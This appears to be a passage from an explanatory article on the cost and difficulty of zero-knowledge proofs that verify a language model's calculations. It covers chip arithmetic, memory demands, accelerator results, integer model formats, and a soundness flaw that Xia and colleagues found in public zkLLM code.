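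The proofs are slow partly because AI chips specialise in arithmetic with short numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, memory allocations for these results totalled about 2.9 terabytes. The work fitted on one chip only because the system processed the layers one at a time. The 13-billion-parameter test needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

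Faster hardware will help, but speeding up one part of a proof may do little for the total. One accelerator in the survey made one step, sumcheck, about eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes meant to speed up zkLLM, which proves a language model's calculations when it answers a prompt. Some helped and others made it slower, and the total time went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tested on AI models or circuits, and none of those was a language model.

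Running the models themselves in whole-number formats that suit the proofs may be more promising. The survey cites one company's report that it proved the calculations of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on a single H100. The model was answering questions, however, and it is uncertain whether training in such formats would produce equally good models.

Auditors also have to check the software that implements the mathematics. In the public version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not connect the weights' values to the claim.
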